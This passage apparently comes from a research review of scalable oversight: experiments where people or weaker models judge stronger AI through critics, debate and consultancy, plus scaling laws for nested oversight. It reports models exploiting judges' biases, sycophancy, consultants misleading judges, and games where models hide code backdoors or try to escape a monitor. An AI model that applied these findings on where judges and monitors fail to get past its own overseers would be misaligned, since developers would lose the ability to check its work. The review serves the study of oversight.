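Two of these studies kept the judge fixed and varied the size of the model being trained, which comes close to testing whether judging gets harder as capability grows. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak medical judge. For all three sizes, the share of wrong marks started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage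 points.

In these experiments, the added error depended on the judge and the length of training, and hardly at all on the size of the model. But the models were all weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their own models could not do. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were more sycophantic.

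The evidence suggests that training a model to please a judge adds systematic error when the judge's mistakes are biased in a way the model can discover, when right answers are rewarded no more than answers that only seem right, and when optimisation continues past the point where true quality peaks. The second condition becomes more common as models grow more capable, because they take on tasks where their judges can't recognise the right answer. Better judges and fresh feedback can delay the harm. Where judges could check the answers, as in the replication with full passages, training for approval made the model more accurate.

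Developers also need to know when to stop training. In most of these experiments, the researchers found the peak by consulting a stronger judge or known answers, but developers of the most advanced models may have neither. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a signal that requires neither. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure closely tracked the reference judges' scores and peaked within 100 training steps of them. Developers can use it to tell when a model has stopped learning the rubric's criteria, but not whether those criteria are the right ones.

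## Experiments in which people judge with AI help

Developers who can't find better judges can try to help the ones they have, and AI is often the most capable help available. Since 2022, researchers have tested AI help by giving people questions they can't reliably answer alone and an AI system that knows more than they do but makes mistakes.

### Sandwiching

Experiments like these need someone who can tell whether the people reached the right answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so its ability is sandwiched between theirs. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, which had absorbed a lot of medical research and a lot of misinformation. The test would be whether people with no medical training could get only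 sound advice from it without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure with three roles. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge but doesn't reliably apply it as the non-experts would like. The experts can tell good work from bad but are not allowed to help until the end. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it does the task well, and the experts then grade the result. In the outer loop, the researchers improve the method of supervision and start again. The goal is a method that works the first time on a new task, without experts to grade the result.

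In their own, much simpler experiment, participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors would not. One task used MMLU, which has exam questions from many school, university and professional subjects. The other used QuALITY, and participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Five people worked on each task. In each group, one person did far better alone than the others and also beat the model, so the researchers excluded those two people.

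| | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored much higher than either the model or people alone. Only four people did each task, so the figures are imprecise, but all eight participants scored above 71% with help. They were also overconfident. On the MMLU questions where their combined vote was almost certain, they were right 81% of the time.

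*Confirmation bias* reanalyses these data and suggests a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result, which is that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model. In the original data, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering incorrectly. This is weak evidence, because hard questions also lead to longer conversations, but a rough calculation supports the same explanation. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess the rest from four options, which gives their unaided score of 57%. If they copy the model instead of guessing, and it is right on 57% of those questions (its score when asked directly), they would score 76%, close to the 75% they actually scored.

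This strategy doesn't require the person to judge the model's answers, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. On QuALITY, the same arithmetic gives 72%, less than the 77% people achieved. There, people could check the model's answers by asking it for a quotation and looking for it in the story.

### Critics and debaters

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were also harder to critique.

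*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presented CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code. For code with naturally occurring model errors, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT made fewer false reports than it did alone and caught about as many bugs. They filtered its output, but *Human-AI Complementarity* notes that the team could not exceed the AI's own performance.

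Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a QuALITY story argued for different answers to a question about it, and people who could not read the story judged the debate. These judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had only the question. Debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judges knew were genuine. Such a quotation works a little like a certificate, because the judge can trust it without trusting the debater. The debaters' main advantage over the judges was access to the story, so the result may not carry over to cases where an AI has the same information as its judge but understands it better.

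Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge may question a single AI system that argues for one answer. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. According to *Confirmation bias*, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, presumably because an opponent could rebut each debater's arguments.

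### Checking an AI that is usually right

A judge gains nothing by trusting a consultant that is wrong half the time. Real AI systems are right more often than that, and people know it, so they may defer when they shouldn't. The two studies in *Confirmation bias* measured this with "open consultancy", in which the AI gives the answer it favours. Each question had two possible answers and came from contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an artificial language. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

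In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, then chatted with the AI and answered again. (The paper names both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the model.) Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 74%. Participants would have scored higher by copying the AI every time. When the AI was wrong, they still found the right answer in 72 of 192 cases, but in 20 of those the AI had switched to the right answer during the chat. In most of the others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Catching contradictions will work less well on models that make consistent mistakes.

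Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant effect on improvement in the planned test. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. That case matters most for oversight, so the idea deserves a larger test. Telling some participants that they could earn a bonus made no detectable difference.

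The second study gave people much more time. Its 106 paid British freelancers each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question on web research, or about 16 hours in all. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning before starting. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer. This group scored 73% and the others 74%. The standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the difference of about −3 to +1 points. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help.

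Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may trust the conclusion too. The effect persisted among participants who earned $15 for each correct answer.

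Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. The group is too small for a precise comparison, but two people in it scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study.

Seeing the AI's answer first may also have deprived people of a useful warning sign, disagreement between their own answer and the AI's. Suppose a researcher who is right 73% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time work separately and make independent errors. On two-option questions, they will agree about 62% of the time, and their shared answer will be right 89% of the time. When they disagree, the AI will be right only about half the time, so those are the questions to examine further. If the AI's answer influences the researcher's, they will agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right.

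### What to show the judge

The form of the help may matter as much as its quality. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, researchers at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to check 1,918 factual sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, the majority of several people 80.6%, and a fact-checking AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human majority's verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

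The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the sentences sent to people. Only one significantly improved overall accuracy. It showed people the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, and raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did much better if the AI was right and significantly worse if it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Arguments for both sides made no clear difference, perhaps because people ignored them. With the evidence-only help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

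After the same pool of people had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the selected evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were working alone. The fact-checking AI had not changed, so its usefulness depended on the gap between its ability and theirs.

Showing people an AI's verdict sometimes helps them judge. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked whether debt-collection filings met legal requirements. Students who saw AI recommendations with quotations from the files were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone. The gains were largest where the work involved a lot of searching. Students could confirm a recommendation by looking at the cited page.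 However, they were judging documents that people had filed in court, and nobody had trained an AI to make those documents look convincing to them.

### Debates about things people half know

Debate had a mixed record with human judges before 2026. It worked when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't read, but debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer QuALITY questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no private text. The five experiments, with 507 people in total, used ten scientific and technological discoveries that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and computers that perform a billion billion calculations per second.

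Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft did or did not exist. They then chose between two more specific claims, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded exploratory research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The participants then chose again. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for an assigned claim and the participant could ask it questions.

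Two groups in the table discussed the question with others after reading a debate, and their figures are from before that discussion. The numbers of people who changed their minds are calculated from the published percentages, and the p-values are corrected for multiple tests.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
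| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Debate, before discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 | 1.0 |

The main debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, which left more room to improve. If the 23 people who changed their minds had done so regardless of the truth, the score would still have risen by about four points. It rose by 16, so the debates helped people find the truth. But the final 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing, or than the 48.8% after consultancy, where the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +24 points.

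Pooling the three debate groups gives a better estimate. Accuracy among their 324 members rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of ten points (95% interval about 5 to 16). Consultancy mainly raised people's confidence, from an average of 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly.

In the main debate group, people who began with a false general belief improved more than those who began with a true one. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong after the debate, while accuracy in the other group rose from 62% to 70%. In a separate experiment with 89 people, the researchers asked about a related claim after the debate to see whether people could apply what they had learned. Accuracy was 58%, compared with 51% before the debate, but 58% was not significantly above chance.

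Combining verdicts was more effective than discussing them. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three after the fact from people who had read the same debate. The majority verdict was right 43% of the time before reading the debate and 63% after, or 65% with votes weighted by confidence. Among people who met to talk, accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

The researchers also showed the debates to AI judges they considered weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. The title is a little too strong, since one weaker AI model did correct its judgments. Most of these judges also had less to gain than the people did, because they already knew most of the answers.

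Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief and others a true one, so that the judges would have more to learn. Across both groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50% to 60%, while Claude Sonnet 4's did not change significantly. These results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions, because the judges were told both to stick to their assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard good reasons. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to give in even when they were right.

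A person who asked Claude Sonnet 4 would have been right about 85% of the time, far more often than people who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that debate is the best way to answer questions like these, though debate may still be useful where nobody has a model they can trust. A consultant that chose its own side (open consultancy) would have been a more demanding comparison than one with an assigned side. According to *Confirmation bias*, no known published test had shown any protocol beating open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

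The debaters had no training in debate, so they were far from the optimal players that the theorems about debate assume. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, and no experts checked them.

### Steering the work before it is done

People can also use AI to explain what they want before a model starts working. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried this with website design in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their system divides a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of smaller decisions. For each decision, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or answers "don't know" or "don't care". The system uses the answers to revise the remaining questions, then writes a requirements document for the site.

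The researchers wrote a detailed description of each of 37 real websites and measured what share of its requirements the finished document met. An AI judge scored the documents, and another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert user.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
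| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline 54% improvement is Gemini 2.5 Pro's relative gain over ordinary conversation, which did worse than asking no questions. Compared with the better alternative, the gains are 17, 2 and 9 percentage points. GPT-5's result also looks odd, because its overall score rose by 17 points over ordinary conversation while none of the document's five parts improved by more than 13. No fixed weighting of the parts can produce that. The main results have no confidence intervals.

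Only one real non-expert took part, on ten cases. The documents improved as that person answered more questions, which is encouraging but weak evidence about people in general. The method also addresses a different problem from the other studies, because users can know what they want without being able to tell whether the finished software is secure. Zhou and colleagues used the signals from simulated users to train the system that asks the questions, penalising it for questions that drew a "don't care". This raised its average score on the documents from 52.7% to 53.6%, and adding expert evaluation raised it to 55.9%.

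### Whether help keeps up with stronger models

For oversight to keep working, help must remain useful as the gap between the judge and the model widens. One way to measure this is the share of the distance to expert judgement that the help closes:

share closed = (accuracy with help − accuracy alone) / (expert accuracy − accuracy alone).

The table applies this to the studies that report suitable figures. Where there is no separate expert score, the answer key counts as 100%. The last column shows how much of the distance people would have closed by copying the AI.

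| Study | People alone | People with help | Share closed | Share closed by copying the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | 57% | 75% | 55% | 26% |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | 49% | 77% | 63% | 41% |
| *Confirmation bias*, chat | 55% | 71% | 36% | 44% |
| *Confirmation bias*, web research | 73% | 74% | 4% | 7% |
| *Human-AI Complementarity*, evidence and AI verdicts combined | 81% | 91% | 55% | 37% |
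| Carro and colleagues, three debate groups | 48% | 59% | 20% | not reported |

None of these studies varies the strength of the AI enough to show whether the share stays constant. Comparing older and newer models across the rows would tell us very little, because the rows differ in their questions, participants and type of help. Carro and colleagues used the same debater throughout. Zhou and colleagues tested three models, but the models came from different companies and did not form a series of increasing strength, and the study did not measure how well people judge. Saunders and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to critique. This does not show which effect was larger for the people judging.

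Researchers have varied the overseen system's strength more systematically in experiments with models as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. The contrast between human and AI judges in the October 2026 debate study suggests that people may respond differently.

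Even if AI help always closed the same share of the gap between judges' unaided accuracy and perfect accuracy, judges with help would become less accurate as their unaided accuracy fell. Suppose help closes half the gap. If unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 50% as models improve, accuracy with help falls from 85% to 75%. Help would then have to close 70% of the gap to keep accuracy at 85%.

A direct test would have the same people judge work from several generations of one model, with the same kind of help each time, and have experts grade every verdict. The tasks would also have to get harder, because people use stronger models for harder work. If the questions stay the same, a stronger assistant may know more of the answers, and people who copy it will appear to be supervising it better.

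### Where the design runs out

Sandwiching depends on experts who know the right answer, so it can't test oversight of work that no expert can judge. It also works on fewer tasks as models improve. Models have already caught up with the expert estimate on MMLU, so repeating the 2022 experiment with them would no longer count as sandwiching. Researchers can move to harder questions, but on some tasks there may eventually be no experts who are better than the best models. A method that works at every capability gap researchers can test could still fail at a wider one.

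*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial solution for tasks that no single expert can handle. Specialists who can't identify the right answer can often rule out a wrong one, as a heart specialist might say that a patient's illness is not a heart condition. Suppose a question has five possible answers and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones, each equally likely to be the one ruled out. When an AI answers wrongly, it will have picked the ruled-out answer a quarter of the time. If this happens on 5% of questions, the AI is wrong on about 20%. This method estimates how often the AI is wrong without a full answer key, but it leaves most of the individual errors unidentified and still requires specialists who can reliably rule something out.

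The other limit is that nearly all of these experiments ask people to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. In the model of a fallible judge, the two answers are far apart in quality, and the judge's problem is a lack of knowledge, which a quotation or a search result can supply. When people have to choose the better of two sound research plans, there may be no fact that settles the matter.

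A sandwiching experiment on excellence would also need experts to rank the work, and experts often disagree about which work is best. Even if a non-expert with AI help had exactly reproduced one NeurIPS 2021 committee's list of talks and spotlights, they would have missed most of the other committee's choices.

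## Experiments in which weaker models judge stronger ones

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, and each usually tests one group of people against one AI system. Researchers who want to vary the capability gap between the judge and the AI therefore use a weaker model as the judge. They can pair any judge with any stronger model, repeat the experiment thousands of times, and measure how the judge's success changes as the gap widens.

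### Two ratings for every model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game. One player is the judge, and the other is a model that tries to get past the judge. Each model plays both parts against the others, and the results give it two Elo ratings, one as a judge and one as the overseen player. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in points into a chance of winning. If the judge's rating is J and the overseen player's is V,

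chance that the judge wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((V − J)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A judge 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or 9.1%.

For general capability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They then model skill at a particular game as a function of this general rating, g:

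skill = E₁ if g is at most g₁

skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂

skill = E₂ if g is at least g₂.

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play the game, so small gains in capability don't increase its skill. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of capability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, the model plays as well as anyone can.

They checked this shape on a version of Nim in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who reaches 16 can't lose, because the opponent must then say a number from 17 to 20. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1, so the first player can always win by starting with 1. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs played one another. Skill was flat among the weakest models, then rose, and levelled off among models that had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the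 curve well.

### When oversight gets harder at a constant gap

This model gives a precise form to the question of whether judging gets harder faster than capability grows. Suppose that developers replace the judge whenever they build a stronger model, so that the overseen model is always Δ points ahead in general capability. Let the judge's skill rise by m points, and the overseen model's by k points, for every point of capability. If b is the judge's advantage over an equally capable opponent at the start, and both models have since gained g points, then

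V − J = kΔ + (k − m)g − b.

The middle term determines how the difficulty of oversight changes over time. If k is larger than m, the overseen model's skill rises more steeply than the overseer's, and oversight gets harder even with a constant capability gap. The table shows the results for a gap of 100 points and a starting advantage of 200.

| Judge's slope (m) | Overseen model's slope (k) | Judge's success at the start | After both gain 400 points | After both gain 800 points |
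| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 57% | 30% | 12% |

Comparing slopes also partly avoids the problem that capability has no agreed unit. Stretching the capability scale changes both slopes by the same factor, so the steeper one stays steeper. The choice of scale still affects what counts as a constant gap.

The plateaus can change the answer, because if the judge has reached its plateau and the overseen model has not, oversight gets harder for a while, whatever the earlier slopes were.

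### Slopes in four games

Engels and colleagues then measured the curves in four games that resemble oversight. Mafia is a party game in which five villagers, who act as the judges, try to identify a secret enemy among them. In the debate game, both debaters count as overseen players. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from its developer and a monitor tries to stop it, while a third model narrates and decides the outcome.

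| Game | Judge's skill as capability rises | Overseen model's skill as capability rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Rises more steeply | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Flat |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat |

The judge's slope was steeper in three of the four games, which is encouraging for oversight. The exception was Backdoor Code, where more capable models were more likely to produce a working fault. Once a fault worked, they were no more likely than weaker models to get it past the inspector. The steep slope in that game therefore came from making the faults, and judging a working fault stayed about equally hard.

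The line for debaters is flat because each debater in the game faces an equally persuasive opponent, which largely cancels out any extra skill. The judge's skill rose on three of the four question sets, including the one used for the main results, and was mostly flat on the fourth.

The Wargames result is harder to interpret. Stronger models didn't escape more often, possibly because models of all strengths used similar strategies. Describing an escape to a narrator is also very different from carrying one out. In all the games, the researchers got models to deceive only by instructing them to. A model that had learned deception through training might get better at it faster as its capability grows.

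Chatbot Arena ratings, the measure of general capability, also have a weakness because they come from people's votes. If voters can't tell an excellent answer from a good one, two models that differ a lot on hard tasks will get similar ratings. That would compress the top of the scale and make both slopes look steeper there than they should.

The four games test whether a judge can catch an opponent or recognise a right answer. This is closer to rejecting bad work than to picking the best of several good pieces, which none of the games requires.

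### Oversight in several steps

A weak judge might oversee a much stronger model indirectly, by overseeing a slightly stronger model that then oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Adding levels narrows the capability gap at each step, but it also adds chances to fail, because every level has to succeed.

With n equal levels and both slopes equal to 1, the chance that all of them succeed is

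[1 + 10^((Δ/n − b)/400)]^(−n),

where Δ is now the whole gap between the first judge and the target. The next table applies this to a gap of 1,000 points.

| Levels | Gap at each level | Success at each level, advantage of 600 | Success overall, advantage of 600 | Success overall, no advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 0.32% |
| 2 | 500 | 64% | 41% | 0.28% |
| 4 | 250 | 88% | 61% | 0.14% |
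| 6 | 167 | 92% | 62% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 100 | 95% | 58% | less than 0.01% |

If the game strongly favours judges, six levels of oversight raise the chance of success from 9% to 62%. If it doesn't favour them, extra levels lower the chance, because even a judge almost as capable as its opponent loses more than half the time. As the judge's advantage grows very large, the best number of levels approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, or about one level for every 174 points of Δ.

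For Mafia, debate and Wargames, the fitted curves imply that the best number of levels rises with the gap. The judge's slope is steeper in these games, so judges higher up the chain have a growing advantage. In Backdoor Code, two levels are best for a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range the overseen models have the advantage, and a single level is best.

For each game, Engels and colleagues used these curves to estimate how often oversight with the best number of levels would succeed against a model 400 points more capable than the first judge.

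| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points | Success of a judge who acts at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Close to 0% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Close to 0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Close to 0% |

Under the ordinary Elo formula, a judge rated 400 points below its opponent would win a single step 9.1% of the time if each side's skill at the task equalled its general rating. The success rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are barely higher than this, even with the best number of levels. The rate for Debate is much higher, but a judge could nearly match it by tossing a coin, so by this estimate a judge learns almost nothing from debate across a 400-point gap.

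Success falls further against stronger systems because the first judge stays the same. A larger total gap requires wider steps or more steps, and each added step is another place to fail. A steep slope for judges helps later in the chain, but the first step still depends on the weakest judge. When the gap reaches about 1,000 points, estimated success is about 50% in debate and close to zero in the other games.

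These percentages are rough extrapolations. The models listed for the experiments had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were 400 points apart. The estimates also assume that the lines continue without levelling off. In Wargames, the overseen model's skill hardly changed with capability, so the low figure probably has more to do with the game favouring the escaping AI from the start than with the size of the gap.

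Nobody ran the chain itself in these experiments, either. The formula multiplies the chances of success at each level as if they were independent, but a failure at one level could make failure at the next more likely. It also assumes that a model is safe to use as the next judge once its own judge has won, but winning a debate or catching a fault in one program doesn't make the overseen model trustworthy.

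### What kind of gap debate can bridge

Most early experiments on debate created the gap between debaters and judge by hiding a text from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) asked whether debate also helps a judge that has all the information but less skill. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued the cases, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models. All these models are now long out of date. The questions came from nine datasets covering reading, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and images, and each had two possible answers.

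| Kind of question | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge can't see the article | Better | Better, except for the weakest judge |
| Judge sees everything but may have less skill | Better | Small gain, no gain or a loss |
| Question includes an image | Better | No clear difference |

In the experiments that involved an article, every judge did best by reading the article itself. Much of debate's advantage there therefore came from giving the judge parts of the article.

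On questions where the gap was in skill, the effect of debate depended on the judge. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate than without one, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as capable as the debaters. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate (p = 0.037), and the result for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). This may mean that a judge can be too weak to follow a debate or too strong to need one. But the one significant gain is weak evidence, since the researchers made many such comparisons.

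Assigning sides favours debate in comparisons with consultancy, so Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own side. The consultant was right on 88% of the questions with articles, 84% of the skill questions and 71% of those with images. Judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

A judge's verdicts can be mostly right and still be useless for training. A judge who approved everything would be right on 84% of the skill questions, but right and wrong answers would earn the same reward. When an opponent argued the other side, judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly and slightly worse when it had chosen correctly, which is probably a good trade for training.

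Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, mainly on the questions with hidden articles. The effect was small on the other text questions. Longer debates didn't help, and neither did choosing the most persuasive of four drafts for each speech. The result for drafts is mildly discouraging because choosing the most persuasive one approximates training a debater to win, but takes less compute.

The debaters in the experiment were not trained to win. Their ordinary training had encouraged honesty, which may have made them poor advocates for wrong answers.

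### When a critic is worth hearing

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a simpler form of debate with newer models in 2026. One copy of a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither copy had to defend an assigned side, and the judge could see the whole problem. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, which had no critic.

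The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column shows, first without a critic and then with one, how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

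| Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
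| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

The first gain falls to 7.3 points when the judge gets simpler instructions, and this lower figure is the safer estimate. Debate helped in three of the five pairs, mostly because judges approved wrong answers less often. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one because it rewards the model for flawed work.

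The gains from debate were larger where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the gains. Among the programming pairs, it was about nine points both in the pair with a large gain and in the gpt-oss pair, which gained almost nothing.

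The strong models were also better at checking than at solving. They solved 60% to 74% of problems alone but gave correct verdicts on 76% to 91%. This supports the idea that checking is easier, though less strongly than it first appears, because a model that approved all its own solutions would give correct verdicts at exactly its solving rate. Only the accuracy above that rate comes from checking.

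In the pairs where debate helped, the judge with a critic scored about the same as the critic itself, within three points. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdict directly. A judge is useful when the critic might be lying, but none of these critics was told to mislead.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first reply reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The method therefore takes little compute, although later exchanges might still be useful for training debaters. The explanation for when debate helps is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs, and it may not apply to tasks without a definite right answer.

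### Errors that judge and judged share

Two judges that are equally accurate overall can differ greatly in how many of a particular model's errors they catch. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, adjusted for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Mistakes were also more similar among more capable models.

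The next table illustrates why this matters. A model answers two-option questions and gets 10% wrong. A judge answers the same questions, gets 20% wrong, and approves the model's answer whenever their answers match. Only the overlap between their errors changes from row to row.

| Share of the model's errors that the judge also makes | Answers approved | Model's errors caught | Approved answers that are wrong |
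| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (independent errors) | 74% | 80% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 82% | 40% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 11.1% |

The judge is right 80% of the time in every row. In the last row, the answers it approves are wrong more often than the model's answers overall, so its approval is evidence against an answer. The judge's test score does not show this, and the rising approval rate could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

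If judges share more of a model's errors as capability grows, a more accurate judge can catch fewer of those errors. Suppose a newer judge gets 15% of the questions wrong but shares 60% of the model's errors. It catches the other 40%, half as many as the less accurate judge with independent errors. Judging could also get harder in this way as AI improves, and an Elo rating averaged over many opponents would partly hide the effect.

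In the 2026 debate study, the proposer and critic were copies of the same model, and the judge always came from the same company. When critics made mistakes, they usually approved wrong answers and rarely invented objections. Critics that shared the proposers' blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would critics that were merely too lenient. Using a critic from a different company would help separate the two explanations. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, which agreed with experts less often on the work of the company's more capable models, may have a similar problem.

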